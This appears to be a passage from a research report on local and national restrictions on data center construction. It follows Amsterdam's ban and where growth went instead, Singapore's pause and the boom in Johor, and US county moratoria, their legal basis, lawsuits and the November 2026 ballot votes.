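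The city's stated reason was legal certainty for developers who had relied on the old policy. Global Switch had also warned of compensation claims, which gave the city a financial reason to be careful. The company may still expand to 65,900 square meters under a 2013 master plan, and it says its rights include a connection of up to 72 MVA.

Equinix, a US data center company, received a building permit in July 2026 for four 60-meter towers in Amstel III. NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) gives the completed site a connection of 80 MW and annual consumption of 779 million kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as all the city's households use. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, because 80 MW running all year comes to only 701 million.) For now the company will build one tower, using capacity on Liander's grid that it requested years ago.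 The ban did not stop the project, but the grid is full, so the other three towers must wait for TenneT's new substations, expected in 2036.

Residents asked the city to stop the Equinix project. The municipality replied that it would face legal action and penalties if it withdrew the permit (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*). The city has also concluded that the grid around Amstel III cannot supply the 5,500 to 8,000 homes planned there.

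The most disputed project is a set of three 85-meter towers near Sloterdijk, in the western port area, which Microsoft will rent in full. The developer first filed plans in 2016, and the province allowed the project to proceed in January 2026. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that the permit application split the project into three parts, which kept it outside the national hyperscale rule. Amsterdam's policy may make that rule easier to avoid, because it requires developers to build upward, and towers need far less than 10 hectares. Estimates of the site's consumption range from that of all households in Haarlem, a much smaller city, to that of all households in Amsterdam. The higher estimate comes from Geef Tegengas, an activist group opposed to the project. On November 6, 2026, protesters broke into the construction site. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Protesters break into Microsoft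 data centre construction site in Amsterdam* that a Reuters witness counted about 100 protesters, while the group said there were 500.

### Where the growth went

By autumn 2026 Amsterdam was only fourth among Dutch municipalities in data center capacity. The consultancy Stratix's inventory, *Niet Amsterdam, maar Het Hogeland heeft de grootste datacentercapaciteit* (2026), ranks them by the maximum power available to servers and other computing equipment. Het Hogeland led with 405 MW after the operator QTS opened 45 MW at Eemshaven in September. Haarlemmermeer, which had joined Amsterdam's pause seven years earlier, had 382 MW, with another 199 MW under construction and 422 MW in permit applications. It would have about 1 GW if developers completed everything.

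Data centers in Hollands Kroon are also expanding. Microsoft's older site at Middenmeer used 1.17 TWh in 2025, an average of about 134 MW and 1 percent of Dutch electricity. Across the highway, the company has two new halls and plans four more. According to Techzine, it bought another 50 hectares there at the end of 2025.

These figures are consistent with displacement, but they don't prove it. The government had chosen Eemshaven and Middenmeer before Amsterdam imposed any limit, and Haarlemmermeer was already part of the same hub. The ban may also have turned away few projects. Gemeente Amsterdam says that no building plans had appeared since the 2020 policy beyond those already known, although this is based on answers the city gave in 2022. Meta's 200 MW at Zeewolde is a clearer loss, but it is uncertain whether or where the company built that capacity instead.

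Smaller neighbors have responded differently. Zaanstad, just north of Amsterdam, banned data centers above the same two thresholds in June 2025, about two weeks after Amsterdam's vote. Uithoorn, to the south, signed an agreement in July 2026 with the developer Switch Datacenters, Liander and dozens of greenhouse growers. *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* (van der Beek, 2026) describes the agreement as a first step toward a data center in an area that was officially closed to them. On December 2, 2026, the province granted an exemption for a site in Aalsmeer, though the developer still needs the municipality's permission to build (Provincie Noord-Holland, *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer*, 2026).

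Noord-Holland province expects its data centers to increase from 67 in 2025 to 83 by 2030 and 92 by 2035, based on current permit applications (NL Times' *Noord-Holland forecasts surge in data centers to 92 sites* (2026)). Leitmotiv, a think tank critical of the industry, counted 26 planned projects needing 1.9 GW. *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?* (van Veen and von Witzleben, 2026) estimated the power of some sites from their floor area. Many sites will have to compete for the same full grid. The trade association warned that companies would invest in other countries' hubs instead, as happened after Singapore's pause, but most of the visible growth has stayed in the Netherlands.

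### Were these sites for AI training?

None of the affected projects has AI training as its stated purpose. Gemeente Amsterdam describes the local data centers as mainly shared buildings where many companies rent space for their equipment. These companies come for fast connections to other networks and to each other, which training does not need. Equinix says its new site will serve Amsterdam companies and gives healthcare as an example of the demand.

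Microsoft's towers are harder to classify because a single large tenant could fill them with AI chips or run ordinary cloud services there, and the permit does not establish which. Meta's plan for Zeewolde dates from before the surge in demand for AI computing that began in late 2022. The director of Global Switch, a company affected by the ban, argued against it by telling a newspaper that the city had to make room for AI development, but did not identify any training project.

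In 2026 the Dutch government refused to invest in an AI "gigafactory", one of the large AI computing centers that the EU wants to build, according to IO+'s *Netherlands says no to AI gigafactory, and that's a problem* (2026). The decision was about public money, and the hyperscale rule would still let a private company build a training site at Eemshaven or Middenmeer if it could get the electricity.

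## Singapore: a national pause and the boom next door in Johor

Singapore's government stopped approving most new data centers in 2019, and since 2022 it has allocated small amounts of capacity by competition. A developer that Amsterdam turned away could apply to another Dutch municipality, but Singapore is a single city, so a developer it turns away has to leave the country. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, has meanwhile become Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center hub. Singapore and Johor together provide the clearest test of whether a national restriction prevents construction or moves it elsewhere.

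### A pause without a statute

Singapore's government could pause data center construction without a new law because the state owns most of the land and decides what industry may build on it. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centers and pause their development on existing state land. In early 2021 a member of parliament asked whether a moratorium existed, what its terms were and when the government had announced it. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the trade minister confirmed a "temporary pause". In effect, the pause would last until the government finished a review, which it did around the end of 2021.

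The minister's main reason was the speed of growth. Over five years the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with 768 MW of IT capacity (power for the computers alone), up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. Data centers used 5.3 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2019 and about 7 percent in 2020, according to the communications ministry (MCI 2021). The 2020 share was half what data centers had reached in Ireland when its regulator acted. Singapore's official reasons also differed from Dublin's. EDB, the government's Economic Development Board, cited the land, water and energy that data centers use and the country's climate commitments, rather than overloaded power lines.

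The climate argument is weaker if developers build elsewhere, because a national target counts only emissions at home. MCI reported that Singapore's data centers had a PUE about 5 to 10 percent better than others in the Asia-Pacific region. The same computers would therefore probably use more electricity in a neighboring country, even though Singapore's own emissions figures would improve.

As in Dublin and Amsterdam, developers could still build sites that already had authorization (DatacenterDynamics, *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*). MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) put the country's IT capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, and by May 2024 the official figure was 1.4 GW. Projects authorized before the pause could explain the increase. But the later figure may include cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.4, 1,000 MW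 of IT capacity would need 1.4 GW in total, which would mean capacity had not grown.

Operators also had room to grow inside their existing buildings. Data centers used 3.40 TWh in 2020, an average draw of 387 MW, which is less than 40 percent of the IT capacity reported for the following year.

### Capacity by competition

The government reopened the sector in July 2022 with a pilot "call for application". Companies submitted proposals, and EDB and the digital regulator, IMDA, chose among them rather than allocating capacity by queue or to the highest bidder. The agencies first planned to divide 60 MW among sites of 10 to 30 MW each, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*, but in July 2023 they awarded about 80 MW.

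IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists the selection criteria. A winning proposal had to reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower with its computers at full load, earn a Platinum rating under the government's green certification scheme, use efficient servers, and explain how it would cut carbon emissions. The agencies also considered how the proposal would help Singapore's international connectivity, how much the company would invest and spend, and whether it would bring other activities such as research.

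The Green Data Centre Roadmap of May 2024 promised much more capacity, with at least 300 MW over the next few years and another 200 MW for operators that used green energy, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. The government also aims to bring every data center to a PUE of 1.3 or lower within ten years, as DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore to unlock 300MW of data center capacity* reports. That target saves electricity but does not limit computing. An operator that improved its PUE from 1.6 to 1.3 could run 23 percent more computers on the same supply.

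A member of parliament asked what share of national electricity data centers would use after the expansion. In MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025), the minister gave no figure but said the growth was in line with the projection that emissions would peak in 2028. Capacity exceeded 1.4 GW in February 2026, according to MDDI (2026), the renamed communications ministry. A week later, MDDI (2026) told parliament that there was no predetermined upper limit on capacity.

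The second call opened in December 2025, and EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) sets out its terms. The agencies received more than 20 proposals and provisionally chose four in August 2026, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026).

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW (2023) | 200 MW (2026) |
| Winners | Equinix; GDS; Microsoft; AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty; Equinix; Keppel Data Centres; ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
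| Required PUE at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | A plan, with no minimum share | At least 50 percent |

The eligible green sources in the second call include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and solar panels on the sides of buildings. The list omits the wind farms an Irish developer would use, presumably because Singapore has no room for them. All four winners will build on Jurong Island, an industrial area where the government has set aside 20 hectares for a data center park of up to 700 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. EDB and IMDA will consider another call in 18 to 24 months. In the meantime, companies with unusually valuable proposals can apply through a separate scheme.

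AI counted for more in the second call than in the pilot. The pilot's strategic test emphasized connectivity, whereas applicants to the second call were asked how they would strengthen Singapore as a hub for technologies such as AI. EDB then listed AI computing first among the strengths of the winning proposals. A government that has little capacity to give out and wants the most economic value from it may well favor AI over ordinary storage and web hosting. The 200 MW could power about 75,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

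The competition has still kept growth slow. The two rounds awarded 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, or 40 MW a year. The average was about 154 MW a year over the five years in the minister's 2021 reply, even though the pause had begun by the end of that period. Construction also takes time. Equinix won 20 MW in 2023 and expected to open the building in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024).

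### Johor's megawatts

Singapore's pause brought Johor US$35 billion in investment, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The investors included Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba, which all develop AI and sell cloud services. Batam, an Indonesian island south of Singapore, is the other nearby alternative, but Reuters described Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary.

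Electricity use grew later than that account might suggest. At the end of 2024, more than two years after Singapore reopened, 19 data centers across Malaysia drew 434.5 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). Eight of them, around Kuala Lumpur, had a combined capacity of 108 MW. The other 11 were in Johor, so they must have drawn between about 327 and 435 MW, including any use that dates from before 2019. Their planned capacity was 2,248 MW.

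By April 2026 Malaysia's national figure was 1,102 MW, two and a half times what it had been 16 months earlier, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026). The property consultancy JLL expects planned projects to increase Johor's figure eightfold to 7,000 MW. This implies that Johor had about 875 MW in mid-2026, more than half of Singapore's total. If developers complete the plans, Johor will have five times as much as Singapore does now.

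Some of the other official figures are much larger because they count power that nobody uses yet. Malaysia's 36 operating data centers have a planned supply of about 4.5 GW, and another 23 under construction have 3.8 GW, according to the national news agency (Bernama, 2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that a minister gave a still higher total of 23.5 GW for 117 data centers. That exceeds the 21.3 GW peak demand that the energy ministry expected for all customers in 2026. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may sign up for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, since the profit from future demand could outweigh the penalty for not using it. The government has lowered its projections because data centers use only about half the power they declare, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*.

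### How much of the boom the pause caused

Singapore's past approvals can be used to estimate roughly how much capacity it turned away. If it had kept approving 154 MW a year, it would have approved about 1,075 MW in the seven years to mid-2026, instead of 280 MW. The difference, 795 MW, is close to Johor's current capacity but only 11 percent of the 7,000 MW planned there. However, approvals had been accelerating: Singapore approved 2.5 times as much capacity in the second five-year period as in the first. If approvals had grown by the same factor again, Singapore would have approved about 2,700 MW over the seven years. The shortfall would then be about 2,400 MW, or a third of Johor's planned total.

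Even the higher estimate explains less than half of Johor's planned boom, and Singapore could hardly have hosted the rest. Running at 80 percent of capacity, 7,000 MW of data centers would use about 49 TWh a year, nearly as much as the roughly 52 TWh that MCI's figures imply all of Singapore used in 2019.

Cost partly explains Johor's boom. Building a data center in Singapore cost US$14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) lists plentiful land, cheaper construction and low electricity tariffs, along with Singapore's pause, as reasons for Malaysia's growth. But Johor had cheap land before 2019 too, so cost alone doesn't explain the timing.

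Demand for AI computing fits the timing of Johor's boom better, especially the rapid growth since 2024. Some of that demand comes from Chinese companies. The United States has barred them from importing advanced chips directly since 2022, and Mustaffa reports that they began renting computing power in Southeast Asia, where data centers could legally operate the same chips. Singapore's land policy may have helped send this demand to Johor, but it did not create it.

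The pause therefore probably influenced where the early projects went, while AI demand and low costs did more to determine how large the hub became. There is little sign that the pause reduced the region's total computing power, and it could have increased it, because companies that had to leave Singapore found room for much bigger sites in Johor. The 14 data centers that Singapore approved before and early in the pause averaged 55 MW, while the 11 Johor projects averaged 204 MW. Johor is also close enough to serve users in Singapore, so inference could move there as easily as training.

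US chip controls may affect Johor more than Singapore's pause affected the region. On November 24, 2026, the US government put Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities on its trade blacklist, citing a risk that some of them were diverting advanced computing hardware to unauthorized users. Malaysia told data center operators not to host or serve them. The former manager who spoke to Mustaffa said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules, though this is a single anonymous estimate. A tenant that cannot get land in Singapore can move to Johor, but moving within the region does not help if the tenant cannot legally use the chips.

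### Johor's own limits

By late 2025 Johor was itself restricting data centers, mainly because of water. In November the state stopped approving sites it classed as Tier 1 or Tier 2. Officials said these could use 50 million liters a day, up to 200 times as much as higher-tier sites (The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025)). Tier ratings normally describe how much backup equipment a data center has, not how it cools its computers, and large commercial sites are usually rated above Tier 2.

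The ban may therefore have excluded few real projects. A year later, the 19 data centers operating in Johor had approval for a combined 21.3 million liters of water a day, or 1.05 percent of the state's treated water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). That is less than half of what officials had attributed to a single low-tier site. The state denied that data centers were causing reservoir levels to fall.

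A second restriction affected more developers. A state official told investors that Johor could not provide water for cooling new sites before mid-2027, when it expects to finish projects that carry water to the south (AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*). Sites with other cooling methods could still go ahead. The Chinese operator ZDATA says it uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed-circuit system. Johor also confined new data centers to designated industrial areas (Kamil, 2025, *No More Approvals For Tier 1 And Tier 2 Data Centres*). These rules affect a data center's design and location, but they don't cap its megawatts or number of chips.

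The national water regulator has been more selective. As of 2024, it had received 101 applications from data centers in Johor and two other states for a total of more than 808 million liters a day, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. It had approved 45 of them, for about 142 million liters a day, less than a fifth of the volume requested.

To save electricity, Malaysia restricted data centers that were not for AI, pv magazine reported in February 2026. Such a rule leaves more of the available power for AI, the opposite of what people who hope resource limits will slow AI want.

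Public resistance grew the same month, when residents of Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, protested against a data center complex. Reuters called the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. By November some homeowners there were thinking of selling, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026). They were concerned about noise, the local environment and the effect of nearby transmission towers on property values. Residents of Batam have also pushed back, according to Khanna's *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (2026).

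Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, responded that the state would not sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026). He said officials would consider water, energy and the environment first when assessing applications.

Tighter rules in Malaysia could move projects a second time. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that investors were already inquiring more about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses in the south. Tuan still ranked Johor among the most stable locations for infrastructure, government support and resources.

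## US counties, cities and ballot measures

A developer that a US county turns away may only have to move to a neighboring county, rather than to another country as developers turned away by Singapore did. US local governments have still imposed hundreds of data center moratoria, nearly all since the start of 2025. In November 2026, voters in more than a dozen places approved permanent bans.

### Counting the moratoria

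*Moratorium Nation*, an inventory by legal researcher Michael Bommarito, lists six measures dated 2024, about 60 dated 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. Its 222 entries include some pauses on solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and cryptocurrency mining, but about 207 mention data centers. Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026) that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

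Published counts of local data center moratoria vary widely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a May count of more than 54 adopted moratoria from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks public subsidies to companies. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 at the end of July, according to S&P Global (2026). But The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* had already reported more than 300 in June. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) put the total at more than 500 towns and counties in August, and *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) put it at 632 jurisdictions in September.

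Adhikari, who works for GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings, counted 632 places where officials had taken some formal step since January 2026. More than half had no moratorium. In 232, officials had only asked for a staff study or a legal review, and in another 120 someone had introduced an ordinance. Another 270 had adopted a moratorium, and 25 had extended one. These categories add up to 647, so a few places were probably counted twice. GatherGov used a language model to sort the meeting records, which adds some risk of error.

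In April 2026, 148 of the 222 entries in Bommarito's inventory were in force and 24 were pending or proposed. Local governments had replaced or rescinded the other 50, or let them expire.

Trackers also count different kinds of rules. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, and at least 28 others that had passed other data center ordinances, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*. Stan's total of places that "block or restrict" data centers could include both groups, and so could Miklian's October count of 603 local restrictions.

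The counts differ partly because of coverage. Ohio leads Bommarito's inventory with 35 entries, but GatherGov does not list it among its eight most active states. GatherGov monitors cities and counties, so it may be missing Ohio's many township moratoria. The Georgia counts are easier to reconcile. Bommarito's April inventory has 24 entries, a Georgia Tech tracker lists almost 40 approved moratoria, and GatherGov's September figures include 45 places at some formal stage.

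About 300 US local governments had probably adopted a moratorium by September 2026. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the counts leave out some townships and pauses that began in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of the effect on computing power, because a township with no data center proposals counts the same as Troup County, Georgia, where a developer wanted to build a campus of nearly 600 MW.

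### DeKalb, Montgomery and Hill

DeKalb County, just east of Atlanta, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 after a developer proposed a campus on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. The county's resolution cited diesel generator emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates. The moratorium was due to end on October 16, 2025, but commissioners have extended it several times. Adhikari reports that it now runs through March 2027, about 20 months after it began, and that commissioners have a study to review before they can lift it.

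DeKalb followed its neighbors Douglas County, which had paused data centers in March 2025, and Coweta County. Coweta received a petition with about 1,750 signatures against "Project Sail", a proposal of about $17 billion on 830 acres. Not every Georgia moratorium was extended. The city of Social Circle let its moratorium lapse, as moratoria are meant to, after it passed its data center regulations.

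In the summer of 2026, the council of Montgomery County, Maryland, outside Washington, unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, which it defined as a facility or group of facilities with a combined demand of at least 25 MW. A site at that threshold could hold about 9,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Because the rule counts combined demand, a developer should not be able to avoid it by splitting a campus into parts, as the developer of Microsoft's Amsterdam towers reportedly did with its permit application.

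The Montgomery pause also applies to any project without a building permit. That is stricter than in Birmingham, Alabama, where two projects already in permitting went ahead. Councilmember Evan Glass said the county needed answers about the Potomac River, electricity rates and nearby communities before it wrote permanent rules. The state had left many of these issues to the county. A bill for a statewide pause stalled in committee in February, and lawmakers failed to create a registry of data centers' energy and water use, though they did pass a law that makes data centers pay for their own energy upgrades.

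On May 12, 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, south of Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium on new data centers and energy storage. Several builders had approached the county in quick succession, and the vote followed hours of hostile testimony. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with", according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). The moratorium appears to have been the first such measure in Texas, but it lasted only two weeks.

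A developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers because Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority. The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium and replaced it with a development checklist. The developer then dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. No court ruled on the county's authority, and the size of the claim was probably enough to make a small county back down.

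### Where the authority comes from

American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. They delegate parts of it to local governments, mostly through zoning laws. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld zoning and told judges to accept a local decision whose merits are "fairly debatable". A moratorium with a plausible planning purpose easily meets that standard, provided the local government had the power to adopt it.

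A local government's power to adopt a moratorium depends on the state. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government can do only what the state has authorized, expressly or by clear implication. Under home rule, a local government can act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states combine the two. Michigan's cities have home rule, for example, while its townships must rely on the state zoning statute. *Moratorium Nation* identifies 13 states that have settled the question by passing an explicit moratorium statute.

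It also identifies two states, Virginia and Pennsylvania, where local moratoria are unlawful. In 1975 Virginia's supreme court struck down an emergency freeze on site plans in Fairfax County because the zoning statutes gave the county no such power. That precedent now protects the world's largest data center market, in Loudoun County. The county concluded publicly that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium. Instead, it ended developers' automatic right to build data centers and required a special exception for each one, a slower process. West Virginia restricted its localities even further in 2025, when it passed a law that stops counties and cities from enforcing any rules specific to data centers.

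A local government with the power to impose a moratorium must also choose the right legal form. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the list of permitted uses, and normally requires public notice, a planning commission review and a hearing. A police power ordinance regulates the activity instead of the land and requires fewer steps, but a court may strike it down if it decides that the ordinance is really zoning. A South Carolina court threw out a building permit moratorium because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. But Georgia's supreme court held in 2001 that a "truly temporary moratorium" doesn't need the procedures for a zoning change, so Georgia counties often act by resolution. DeKalb County may find it harder to argue that its moratorium is "truly temporary" because it has extended it repeatedly.

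### Time limits and takings

State laws set very different limits on how long a pause can last. Utah allows six months at first. Washington State allows six months, or a year if the local government adopts a work plan. California starts with 45 days and allows extensions up to a total of two years. Bommarito found a median of 365 days among the moratoria that gave a numerical length.

Courts also expect a government to work on its study during a moratorium. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), Minnesota's supreme court required good faith, a limited duration and prompt work on the promised study. North Carolina's statute allows an extension only if officials have taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to finish. These requirements make it hard to use a moratorium to block data centers indefinitely, whatever the study finds.

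The constitutional limit on moratoria comes from the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that owners may be owed compensation even for a temporary taking, which raised the possibility that governments would have to pay owners for every moratorium. The Court settled the question in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had frozen development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months in total while it wrote a land-use plan, and more than 2,000 property owners sued.

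The Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary moratorium does not automatically require compensation. Ten years earlier, in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, it had made compensation automatic only for regulations that permanently remove all economically beneficial use of land. The owners could not meet that test by looking at the 32 months in isolation, because a court must consider the property over its whole life, including the value it regains once the moratorium ends.

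Courts judge takings claims against moratoria by three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the owner's economic loss, how much the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The economic factor favors the county in a typical data center pause, since the owner can still farm the land or build a warehouse on it. The county is more likely to lose if a developer has already bought land and paid for engineering in reliance on the old zoning, or if the pause targets one developer instead of a whole type of building.

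The Court set no maximum length, but it advised "special skepticism" toward moratoria of more than a year. Montgomery County's pause is set to last longer than that, and DeKalb's passed the one-year mark in July 2026. Both should still be defensible if the studies make progress.

Many other moratoria are weaker than the doctrine allows because of how officials wrote them. Bommarito read 348 moratorium texts and found that 59 percent did not define the use they were pausing. Some 77 percent contained no exemptions, which exposes them to claims from developers who already have permits. Fewer than one in four included the detailed findings that courts look for.

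### Imperial County and other lawsuits

Imperial County, California, imposed a one-year moratorium that blocked what would be the largest data center in the state. California lets local governments adopt an emergency ordinance without the usual zoning procedure, but only if they find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer argues that community opposition alone cannot meet that test. According to WilmerHale, the court pressed the county at a hearing on July 28, 2026, to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified the moratorium. Adhikari reports that a court had invalidated the moratorium by September, but gives no details of the ruling.

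If the ruling is as Adhikari describes, other California pauses could be vulnerable. Escondido's council called its 45-day moratorium proactive and noted that the city had no pending applications. That is sensible planning, but a city with no applications does not seem to face an immediate threat.

In North Carolina, the developer ECO TIP West is suing Chatham County over a planned 750 MW data center, enough for about 282,000 B300 chips. The company says it spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county permit that confirmed the project was allowed by right. It argues that this gave it vested rights under state law that a later moratorium cannot remove. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued.

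The main arguments in the Hill, Imperial and Chatham cases concern state law: whether the county had the power to act, whether there was an emergency and whether the developer already had a right to build. *Tahoe-Sierra* offers little protection against these arguments. A careful county attorney can avoid most of these problems, but a county acting in a hurry often doesn't take the time.

### The votes of November 3

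Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and 40 results went against development, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
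| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Defeated |
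| Non-binding question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | Against data centers |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Only three of the 41 measures were moratoria. Seventeen were bans with no end date, and nine were advisory and had no legal force. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but this overstates the effect of the advisory votes.

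Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns there that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three. Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which probably explains the difference. Several Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) reports that a residents' group in Trenton, in southwest Ohio, collected the signatures to put that limit into the city charter. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution, which needed 413,487 signatures, used the same threshold.

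The approval rules let a project go ahead if voters agree to it. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one for any project costing more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. Ballotpedia News reports that the city had been considering a campus there of 800 MW and 11 buildings, at an estimated $8 billion. That works out at $10 million per megawatt, so the threshold is equivalent to about 45 MW. (The estimate is a third of Epoch AI's typical cost for AI data centers, presumably because it leaves out the computers.)

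Many of the places voting were small. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters defeated four rezonings for a proposed $6 billion data center. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the campaign needed 1,122 signatures to force the vote, or 35 percent of the ballots cast in the last election for governor, which means only about 3,200 people voted in that election. The project might have drawn 600 MW if it cost as much per megawatt as Janesville's, or 200 MW if the price included the computers. Developers look for cheap land in places with few residents, so a small electorate can block a very large data center.

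Votes earlier in the year followed the same pattern. The first appears to have been in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of roughly 12,000 (Katzenberger 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for certain large tax districts, which cities use to finance development. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers, becoming the first US city to do so by public vote. Its council had sent the ban to voters to make it harder to challenge in court, and only another public vote can repeal it.

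Larger places mostly did not make binding decisions. Joliet, one of the bigger cities in Illinois, asked voters whether its council should approve data centers for AI, and nearly 80 percent said no, but the question was advisory. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) also reports results from four townships in Madison County, Illinois, where between 74 and 83 percent voted against data centers.

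These 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents had organized before anyone voted. The results also leave out campaigns that failed before reaching the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, residents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive was not open to a referendum. But polling suggests that opposition extends beyond the towns where opponents organized. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

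A petition for a popular vote can also undo the compromise that a moratorium was meant to produce. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had met the exit condition by writing a new zoning district for technology projects. Residents thought the new rules were too weak and submitted 700 signatures for a referendum. The council repealed the rules in March 2026, partly because they would have been suspended for months before a vote.

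### Across the county line

Linn County, Iowa, approved an 18-month moratorium on new data centers in July 2026, by two votes to one. It applies only to unincorporated land, which is outside any city's limits. According to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026), Sami Scheetz, the supervisor who voted against it, argued that it would send projects to smaller municipalities with weaker rules and less staff to negotiate with a company such as Google.

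Google was already exploring a site near Palo, a town of fewer than 1,500 people beside the closed Duane Arnold nuclear plant. The county's pause does not apply inside Palo's limits. This fits Scheetz's argument but does not prove it, because the plant may have attracted Google regardless of what the county did. Palo had also finished its own data center ordinance that summer, so it was not as unprepared as the argument implies.

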